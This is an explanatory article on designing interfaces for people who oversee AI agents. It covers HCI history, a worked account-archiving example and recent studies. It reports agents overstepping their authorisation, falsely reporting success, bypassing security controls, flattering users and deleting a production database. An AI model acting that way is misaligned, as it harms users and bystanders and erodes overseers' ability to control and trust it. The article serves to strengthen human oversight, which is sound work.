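# Designing interfaces for overseeing AI agents: what human-computer interaction research teaches

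## What an oversight interface does, and the design ideas behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human input between them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent given a request such as "book me the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon" opens a browser, searches, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes agents that operate ordinary websites by repeating three steps. A model reads the state of the screen, a language model generates the next command based on the user's goal, and a controller carries out the command by simulating a person's mouse and keyboard. Each operation on the outside world, such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file, is a tool call, and a long task may contain hundreds.

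The overseer of an AI agent is the user, developer or employee who directs it and is responsible for catching its errors. The oversight interface is the set of displays and controls that let the overseer see and change what the agent plans, does and has done. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, observes that people have handed some of their decisions to agents while remaining "ultimately accountable for outcomes", so they need control while the agent plans, while it acts and when they judge what it produced.

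### What the overseer sees, and how errors get past

Suppose a company asks an agent to archive its inactive customer accounts and email their owners. A customer support employee is the overseer. Before it acts, the agent proposes a plan: find every account with no login in the past twelve months, archive those accounts, and send each owner a notice. The employee approves, and the agent finds 1,200 accounts. Before the archiving starts, the employee sees a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. While the agent works, a trace at the side of the screen shows its steps, its stated reasons and the evidence it used. The result is a short message at the end, reporting 1,200 archived accounts and 1,200 sent emails.

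In this job, the company can restore an archived account in a moment, but it cannot take back an email that a customer has already read.

Suppose that forty of the 1,200 customers never log in because their own software connects to the service automatically. They use it daily and pay every month. The employee read the plan and thought "no login in the past twelve months" was a sensible definition of "inactive". The permission prompt showed only an archiving command and a column of account numbers, and the payment records were several hundred lines down in the trace. The forty paying customers received an email saying that their accounts were closed, but the final message reported success because every tool call had succeeded. A mistake like this, which produces no visible sign of failure, is called a silent error.

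The employee was present the whole time and clicked "approve" twice. Both clicks were rubber-stamping, meaning approval without an evaluation that could have led to a refusal. Even a diligent person looking at that column of account numbers would have had no better grounds for refusing. The employee could also have missed the problem for other reasons, such as answering a customer's call when the important line scrolled past, believing that the agent was only drafting the emails, or having already clicked through sixty harmless prompts that morning.

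### Ideas from before there were agents

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, found most of these failures decades ago in text editors and training simulators. Their explanations are still the best place to start, though some apply to agents better than others.

The oldest of these ideas is augmentation, which means designing computers to extend a person's ability to think and judge rather than replace it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". When the architect sketches an excavation or moves a wall, the clerk redraws the building. It also calculates that one window will throw the sun's glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the trained person, tools, concepts and working methods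 together, as one system. This approach also suits the oversight of agents, since an approval button is worth little to someone who has no method for deciding when to press it. His division of labour fits less well, because his architect made every design decision, whereas an agent settles hundreds of small questions by itself, such as what counts as inactive. The overseer therefore needs help in judging choices that he or she did not make.

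The idea of direct manipulation comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In this style of interface, people act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once, as when they drag a document into a folder. Shneiderman's favourite example in *Direct Manipulation* (1983) was driving, where a driver turns the wheel, watches the scene shift and corrects the turn. He asked readers to imagine typing a command to turn left by 30 degrees and then another to find out where the car was, which was roughly how a lot of office software worked at the time. Someone who delegates to an agent gives up direct control but can still see the work, because a screen can show objects such as accounts and draft emails whoever is changing them.

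*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains why such interfaces feel easy in terms of two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates what the machine displays from what the person needs to know to tell whether the goal has been reached. The paper illustrates the gulf of evaluation with an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. The gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. A dial that shows the rate would make this calculation unnecessary.

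The column of 1,200 account numbers is a gauge of this kind, and a line reading "40 of these accounts paid last month" would be the dial. Agents have also narrowed the gulf of execution, since many people can now cross it in a few seconds by typing a sentence. The gulf of evaluation has probably widened, because a person who did not do the work can't check the result against a memory of doing it.

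Another group of failures comes from modes. A mode is a state of the system that changes what the same input does or, with agents, what the agent may do. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended, and traced mode errors to misclassifying the situation. In one experimental text editor, a writer who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode would delete the whole manuscript and lose the ability to undo the deletion. Larry Tesler spent much of the 1970s at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre getting rid of modes, and with Tim Mott built Gypsy, an editor in which a person could simply click and type. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*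 (2012), Tesler allows that a mode can be good when it fits a familiar metaphor, such as picking up a brush, and is indicated where the user is almost certain to be looking. If an agent drafts in one mode and sends in another, a user can make a mode error by replying "looks good" as a comment on the wording when the agent will treat it as an order to send 1,200 emails.

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, offered an explanation for why careful people keep making mode errors. According to Raskin (1997), in *Looking for a Humane Interface*, a person can pay conscious attention to only one thing at a time, called the locus of attention, and must do everything else by habit. Someone writing a letter is thinking about the letter and therefore not about the state of the editor, however plainly the screen displays it. *The Humane Interface* (Raskin, 2000) made this a foundation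 for design in general, using "humane" to mean fitted to the limits of the human mind.

Raskin wanted people to operate an interface by habit so that they could give the task their full attention. An overseer should likewise be able to open a trace or find the stop button without thinking, but deciding whether to approve should take some thought. A click that people repeat all day tends to become a habit, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

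### The debate of 1997

Researchers had been considering for some time whether people should hand work to software at all. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts noted that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or agent. They wondered which view users would come to prefer. In 1997 Shneiderman publicly debated the question with Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January and again in Atlanta in March. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

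Shneiderman argued that people would be willing to take responsibility for their decisions only if they understood the display, felt in control and could predict what the system would do. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, with age along one axis and days until a decision on treatment along the other. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took longer. The chart also had yellow streaks that his team took for a bug, but clicking on them revealed a set of drug arrests from one county on one day. Nobody had thought to look for this pattern, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person notices in a tenth of a second.

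He also objected to agents in general. He argued that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encouraged people to treat the computer as responsible for failures, when the cause was always a programmer or an operator. He said that people in cockpits and nuclear control rooms who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped them. In a conference paper from the same year, which the blog post *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents* quotes, he was "skeptical that user intentions are so easily determined" from vague statements of a goal.

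Maes argued that past a certain workload, people delegate, because they need "extra eyes or extra ears" and extra hands as well. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held only what its one user had put there, and that user was usually a professional. By 1997, computers were connected to a constantly changing network that nobody could map, the typical user had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods on its users' behalf. The owner of a CD could tell the agent to ask for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to wait most of two months before dropping the price.

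Maes thought a better interface would not solve this, because people do not want to do some jobs even with a perfect one. If her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still would not fix it herself. She would tell a mechanic what was wrong, give up control over the details and be content if the car ran.

Then someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes replied that she had been working on a different kind of problem, where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, is not very serious. She had chosen it because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing, so her case for delegation depended on errors not being very serious.

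Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. She said an agent's interface must let users understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and must give them control whenever they want it. Shneiderman said he might have written her slide on these requirements himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, which he was happy to have working out of the user's sight, like the engine management in a car, as long as the part users see stayed predictable. He also asked the promoters of agents to show people what was happening, so that they could "monitor and supervise the performance of agents", and complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics. Maes accepted that people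 should take responsibility for the agents they use. She attributed the remaining disagreement to subject matter, since Shneiderman worked with trained users and orderly data and she worked with casual users and the web.

An accident during the Atlanta debate illustrates the problem better than either speech. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was already a sort of agent. While they were talking, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was taking pictures with that camera, and almost all came out unusable. Wexelblat pressed the button for every shot, but he did not know that the camera focused on whatever lay in a small area at the centre of the frame, and it had locked on to a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instruction, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for a design without proper feedback.

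### What capable agents have settled

Maes was right that people would delegate. They now hand over whole tasks in a sentence or two, and agents finish many of them. In 2025, Shome and colleagues had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple jobs of the kind that companies advertise. The participants were generally successful, and agents have improved since. Shneiderman's doubt about vague goals no longer holds as a general claim, and neither does his verdict, in the same debate, that natural-language interaction had not been a success. An agent today might well find the cluster of drug arrests too.

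His demand for supervision has held up much better. Participants in that study often got the result they wanted but still struggled with the agents. They misjudged what the agents could do. The agents acted as though they had already earned people's trust, and produced more messages than people could comfortably follow. These are failures of understanding and control, the two requirements on Maes's slide. The study was small and didn't measure how many errors went unnoticed, so it doesn't show how much harm these failures do. But the difficulties it recorded make it hard to believe that more capable models alone will remove them.

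Designers are still working on the compromise that Shneiderman sketched in 1997, in which agents work out of view beneath a display that the user manipulates directly. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes the tension between direct manipulation and delegation as still central to the design of AI interfaces. *Software as Content* (2026) argues that chatting with an agent is a friendlier version of using a command line, because the person again has to describe changes to things they can't see. It proposes that the agent build a small application that shows the state of the task and lets the person act on it directly, and that the agent use only text when a sentence is enough.

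People no longer observe Maes's condition, though no one has refuted it. Agents now work on tasks in which an error can do serious harm. In the customer-accounts job, the archiving would have met her condition, because the company can restore a wrongly archived account in a moment, but the emails would not have. Inspecting the agent's work only when it is done, as one would a car mechanic's, is reasonable for the archiving. It is useless for the emails, because by then forty paying customers have read theirs. Having the employee control every step would protect those customers but require 1,200 separate decisions, most of them about accounts that really are inactive.

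## Deciding which errors a person should catch, and when to ask

An overseer can't approve every step or leave every error to the end. The designer therefore has to start by listing the errors that could matter in the job, then decide for each one whether a person should be involved and, if so, when that person could best catch it.

### Listing the errors

Users' memories are a poor source for a list of errors to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to do a delegated task as they expected. Only about half described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds the researchers had already identified. When participants then read short scenarios, every kind was familiar to at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had encountered it,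 but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

The 23 kinds came from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, 4,367 of which described at least one failure. In 29% of the reported failures, the agent ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. In 27% it departed from its instructions or the plan, in 17% it gave a false account of the work, its tools or its sources, and in 16% it misjudged its own authority. The list makes a good checklist, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. Most of the posts came from programmers, people post about what annoys them, and the ranking by number of posts did not correlate with how many participants had experienced each kind.

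Participants generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, while wrongly claiming to lack a tool scored 1.83. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of harm or detection, but they are a reason not to build an interface around whatever users complain about most. Only five of seventeen people said they had experienced a bypassed security control, and others may have experienced one without noticing.

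For each error on the list, the designer then needs to know how much harm it would do, whether anyone could undo it and how fast it would take effect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents, which are evidence of what can happen but not of how often. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the stranger's place. The stranger had no connection with the agent or its user and no interface through which to object, so an estimate of harm that counts only the overseer's own losses would miss this case.

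### Before, during or after the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work:

- **Prior limits:** developers configure the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it may never delete.
- **Co-planning:** developer and agent draft a plan together and break the task into small pieces.
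- **Real-time monitoring:** the developer watches the agent's actions or stated reasoning and steps in if necessary.
- **Later review:** the developer checks and corrects the finished work.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer also asked what people did before, during and after the agent's run, so the division into those stages partly reflects the questions. The more informative result is that people talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored anything in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now take on much longer jobs, which makes real-time monitoring more useful in principle but much harder to sustain.

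It is best to catch a misreading of the task before the agent starts work, because correcting it then takes one sentence and every later step would build on the mistake. Actions that would never be acceptable should also be ruled out before the work starts, because a person watching the agent can't catch a deletion that takes nine seconds. A standing rule, meaning a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action, can block them without a person having to catch each one.

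Watching suits errors that build up slowly, such as an agent going round in circles, though a limit on time or spending can replace most of the watching. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants began setting explicit limits on time and the number of rounds after an agent overdid a task, and some of the developers in the interviews checked on the agent when a run was unusually long. Later review is enough for changes the overseer can easily undo. The agent has to pause and ask before an irreversible step whose details emerge only during the work, such as sending an email to recipients who weren't known at the start.

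| Error | If it goes through | When to catch it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the task: "inactive" includes paying customers | Every later step inherits it | Before the work | A person correcting the plan |
| An action that is never acceptable: deleting the customer database | Severe, perhaps permanent, over in seconds | Before the work | A standing rule |
| An irreversible step with late details: emailing the wrong customers | No way to take it back | Just before the step | A person answering a question |
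| A loop without progress | Costs grow slowly | During the work | A time or spending limit, then a person |
| A reversible change: archiving the wrong account | The company restores the account | After the work | A person reviewing the changes |
| A false report of success | Hidden until someone relies on it | After the work | A person comparing the report with system records |

Reviewing a plan before approving it can catch a misreading of the task, but not the agent's later departures from the plan. Departures from the expected course, including from approved plans, made up 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit posts, yet several of the interviewed developers treated an approved plan as a reliable account of what the agent then did.

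### How often agents overstep

Overreach is an action beyond what the person asked for or authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best current measure in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They turned 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but overreaches if it posts there from the user's account. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination.

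Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so success did not show that they had acted with restraint. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overreach (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). On matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached about as often when the action would cause direct harm as when it would not.

Zhang and colleagues measured the 19.2% rate in scenarios based on cases in which an agent had overstepped. They recreated the pressures behind those cases and deliberately left the forbidden route open. Many everyday tasks lack these conditions, so 19.2% should not be taken as the rate in ordinary use. However, they counted only the overreach they had specified for each task, so they will have missed some. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents, but its scenarios were also built to elicit overreach, so the agreement is weak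 evidence that one in five is a general rate.

A third benchmark suggests that the rate depends heavily on the product. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. Three permissive coding tools overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found no such advantage, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7% for all three of their harnesses. The two teams used different tasks and set-ups, and neither result establishes how often a given product will overstep in a given office, so designers need to measure that.

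Qu and colleagues also found that overreach by one tool, Claude Code, rose from 0% to 17.1% when they removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical requests. This is a reason to write limits down, at least for dangers the user can foresee.

Asking seems to help as well. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, against 21.6% for the others. The agents chose when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. More importantly, the "user" was a program instructed to refuse any proposal outside its authority, whereas a real person would let some through.

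### When a question is worth its cost

In 1999, two years after the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine their approaches. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked the user or did nothing, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting.

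Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Acting is worth a lot if the user wants the service and may do harm if not. The value of doing nothing also depends on whether the user wants the service. On a graph of expected value against the probability that the user wants the service, each option is a straight line. The program should act only above the probability at which the lines cross.

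The same reasoning gives a simple rule for deciding whether an agent should ask before an action. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the overseer notices if asked, L the loss that a refusal would avoid and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the overseer pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the action is wrong and he or she misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

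**p × d × L > c**

Suppose one action in 500 (0.002) is wrong, a wrong action loses $500, and each question costs $0.50, or 36 seconds of a person paid $50 an hour. If the overseer catches 80% of wrong actions, each question prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.80, so asking saves money. If the overseer catches only 13.6%, each question prevents an average loss of $0.14, which is less than it costs. At that detection rate, asking saves money only when a wrong action would lose more than about $1,840.

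The value of p here is an assumption, because the benchmarks measure overreach per task rather than per action. With p = 0.002, a task of 100 independent actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong action, so an error rate that looks negligible for one action can be serious over a whole task.

The rule also leaves out the cost of refusing a correct action. With p = 0.002, 998 of every 1,000 questions concern correct actions. If the overseer refuses 1% of these, at $10 each, the average cost of a question rises by about $0.10. This wouldn't change the answer at a detection rate of 80%, but it would matter in a closer case.

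A bigger problem is that d depends on how many questions the overseer gets. If one action in 500 is wrong, an overseer will typically approve hundreds of harmless actions between bad ones. Because approving is nearly always right, it becomes a habit of the kind Raskin described, and the overseer has less time for each question as the queue grows. Wang and colleagues warn that an approval step can "decay into a rubber stamp". A designer who applies the rule to each action separately, and assumes d is always that of a fresh and attentive reader, will therefore ask far too often.

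An agent might take 100 actions a day, each with p = 0.002. Ten of them could lose $5,000 each, and the other ninety $500 each. If the agent asks only about the ten, and the overseer catches 80% of errors, the questions are worth $75 a day after their cost. Each of the other ninety also passes the test on its own, by $0.30, so the designer adds them and expects to gain another $27. But if a hundred questions a day cut the detection rate to 40%, the ten important questions are worth only $35, the other ninety lose $9, and the total drops to $26. The detection rates are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. The full cost of an extra question includes the errors it causes the overseer to miss elsewhere.

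A designer should therefore usually try to raise d before adding questions. In the customer-accounts job, asking about each of the 1,200 emails would cost $600 and take twelve hours, and it would achieve almost nothing if each question showed only an account number. A single question, such as "40 of these accounts paid last month. Email them too?", would take a minute or two, and the employee would almost certainly answer it correctly.

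Horvitz also suggests that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. An agent can likewise draft emails without sending them. This reduces L, and if L is small enough, the agent does not need to interrupt anyone.

### Supervising several agents

One person may also oversee several agents at once, each with its own questions. Researchers who study how people operate robots worked on this problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work acceptably without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. A common way to estimate it is

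**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

where interaction time is how long the robot needs from the person at each visit. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the formula gives 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. While the overseer deals with one, the other four are working, and by the time the overseer has visited all four, the first needs attention again.

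This is an upper limit, and it is easily lowered. An overseer with five such agents is busy every minute, so if two need help at once, one has to wait. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the measure assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. An overseer who switches between agents has to remember what each was doing. If that takes three minutes per visit, the interaction time rises to eight minutes and the fan-out drops to 3.5, or three agents in practice. Agents can also interfere with each other. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, had to make certain assumptions of independence to predict how robot teams would perform, and two agents editing the same files would break any such assumption.

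Neglect time is also hard to know for AI agents. An agent making a silent error looks just like one that is doing well, whereas a robot that has stopped or hit a wall is visibly in trouble. For an action like the nine-second deletion, the safe neglect time is practically zero, however reliable the agent has been so far.

More capable agents will not necessarily let one person supervise more of them. An agent that can work alone for 200 minutes instead of 20 also produces more to check. If checking time grows in proportion, from 5 minutes to 50, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) is still five. To supervise more agents at the same standard, the overseer needs to understand each piece of work faster.

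*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source dashboard from ETH Zürich that aims to make that possible. The dashboard shows running agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each at a desk. Opening a desk brings up a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, and the agent's files. The overseer can interrupt with a message or change the task. An automated manager can also check an idle agent's work against the task and send it back if something is missing, so the overseer doesn't have to check every idle agent.

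Zhao and colleagues had eight people answer questions about recorded traces, using AgentGUI for one trace and an existing dashboard for another. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

If an overseer only looked things up, a 38% saving would cut the five-minute visit to about three minutes and raise the fan-out from five to seven. But the participants knew what they were looking for and, from the quiz, where to find it. An overseer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, in one of several running agents. The study didn't test this, and Zhao and colleagues leave live steering of several agents to future work. For now, a designer would do better to start well below the calculated number and add agents only while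 the overseer keeps catching planted errors.

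## Presenting a plan so that it can be corrected

An overseer can correct a misreading of the task before the work starts only if the plan reveals it. For the customer-accounts job, an agent might propose this:

1. Find inactive accounts.
2. Archive them.
3. Notify the owners.

The employee has nothing to disagree with because the plan only restates the request more neatly. For someone to correct a plan, it has to include the agent's own decisions and their consequences, and the person has to be able to change each decision immediately.

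| Part of the plan | What the employee sees | What the employee can change |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as the agent understood it | Archive accounts that nobody uses, and tell their owners | The wording |
| Assumptions | "Inactive" means no login in the past twelve months; automatic connections do not count as logins | The period, and what counts as use |
| What the job will touch | 1,200 accounts, 40 of which paid last month | The list, by removing single accounts or whole groups |
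| Steps | Archive the accounts, show the result, then send the emails | The order and content of the steps |
| What nobody can undo | 1,200 emails, leaving at 9:00 tomorrow | The text, the time, or whether to send them at all |

The definition alone would not have protected the forty paying customers, since the employee had read it and approved. To expose the mistake, the plan must include the number of paying customers affected, 40, which the agent can supply only if it looks up the accounts first. This lookup doesn't change the accounts, so it is usually safe to allow. When the employee removes the paying customers from the plan, the display should immediately show 1,160 accounts and 1,160 emails so that the employee can see the effect of the edit.

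Capable agents still get definitions like this one wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a coding agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, and the written brief pointed this out. Without guidance, the agent invented a stand-in for "left the company" from the same data it then used to make the predictions, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks had this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. A plan that listed the stand-in on its own line would at least have shown them that they had a decision to make.

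### How co-planning works

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype for co-planning from Microsoft Research. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent, the orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan in ordinary sentences, giving each step a title, some details and the name of the specialised agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite the steps, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The orchestrator revises the plan and shows it again until the user accepts it.

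The orchestrator then works through the accepted steps in order. Before each new instruction, it checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, it drafts another and asks the user to approve it.

The user and the orchestrator work from the same text, so nobody has to translate an edit into a hidden format. A plan written as a program could express more, but fewer users could read it. But a model has to interpret a plan written in ordinary sentences, and it may not follow it.

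Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) partly address this with *Cocoa*, a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent. A researcher highlights a question in the document, the agent proposes several plans, and the researcher picks one and edits it like any bulleted list. A switch beside each step assigns it to the researcher or the agent. The agent can run the whole plan, pausing only at the researcher's steps, or stop after every step.

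The researcher can also edit a step's output. If they delete an irrelevant paper from the search results, the next step never receives it. This is more reliable than asking the agent to ignore such papers, because the agent has no instruction to interpret. Likewise, in the customer-accounts job, removing the paying customers should delete their forty entries from the list that the archiving and emailing steps use, not just add a sentence to the plan.

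### What users did with their plans

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a model playing the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. The agents answered 30.3% correctly on their own and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the agents' plan, but it also helped when they got stuck and supplied an answer when they had none, so planning accounts for only part of the gain. It also knew the right method from the start, which a real overseer often doesn't.

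Twelve people then used Magentic-UI in hour-long sessions, having it work on three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Four thought the agents followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that their changes had no effect. Five found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded. One said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't yet have a clear idea of how the system worked.

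Letting users edit the plan did not ensure good results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report that, apparently in the same sessions, 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to the end produced wrong results. Users can add a preference from what they already know, but finding a mistake is harder because they have to notice that something the agent presented as right is wrong.

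Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. The researchers rated Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat), but their ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. They spent 34% of the session inspecting outputs with Cocoa and 54% with chat. Of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. In the lab, most gave every step to the agent. The seven who went on to use Cocoa for a week kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions and close reading.

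People use the controls and feel that they can direct the work, which are good reasons to make plans editable. But the study compared Cocoa with a chat window, so it doesn't show which of Cocoa's features made the difference. People can also feel able to direct an agent without noticing when it is making a mistake, and Feng and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed more errors.

### Why a plausible plan gets approved

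*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning leads them to trust the right plans. The study randomly assigned 248 people to four versions of an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Some people could edit the plan and others could not. Within each group, some checked every action and others let the agent run. Everyone did the same six simulated errands, three with flawed plans and three with correct ones, and reported whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

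The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene later. The trust figures are derived from the study's scores for how well people's trust matched the plan's quality.

| Errand | Researchers' rating of the plan, out of 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
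| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust was almost no indication of whether the plan was right.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better overall, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. Editing raised the share of correct results for the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. For the alarms, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who let the agent run, and from 89% to 82% among those who checked each action. Average plan quality fell slightly, and people who worked on the plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

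The currency plan shows why people found the flaws hard to see. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both trades, with the right amounts, under one main heading. But this assistant turned each main heading into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix the plan, a person had to remember this rule from the tutorial and put each trade under its own main heading. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

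This is a weakness of the study as well as an explanation. Some of the flaws broke the rules of an unusual piece of software, so a sensible person could miss them. A modern agent could easily carry out two trades under one heading. The participants were also paid crowd workers handling invented accounts, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People with their own money at stake might have read more carefully. Designers therefore can't use the study to estimate how often overseers will approve bad plans today.

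People are likely to keep trusting flawed plans, though. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted them because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. A reader can check both qualities in seconds, and language models are very good at producing them. Whether a plan will work depends on facts outside the text, such as how the software treats headings or which customers connect automatically. As models improve, their plans will contain fewer crude mistakes, and the remaining errors will probably look even more reasonable.

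A designer can respond by directing attention to the plan's assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a designer who only asks people which version they like could pick the less effective one.

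The result comes from writing tasks in which the draft already existed, so it may not carry over to plans for deleting files or sending emails. It does suggest that in the customer-accounts job, the agent should ask about the assumption directly: "Should a customer whose software connects automatically count as inactive?" The employee can answer that from knowledge the agent lacks, whereas "Approve this plan?" encourages only a glance at the plan's structure.

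### When the plan stops fitting the work

In He and colleagues' study, the task involving a trip to Japan almost always went wrong even though its plan was correct. Under the plan, the agent would offer several itineraries and the user would choose one. When the agent ran by itself, it usually chose one that did not match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, those who checked each action got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who let the agent run. Users could not have caught the wrong choice by reading the plan, however carefully, because the itineraries did not exist yet.

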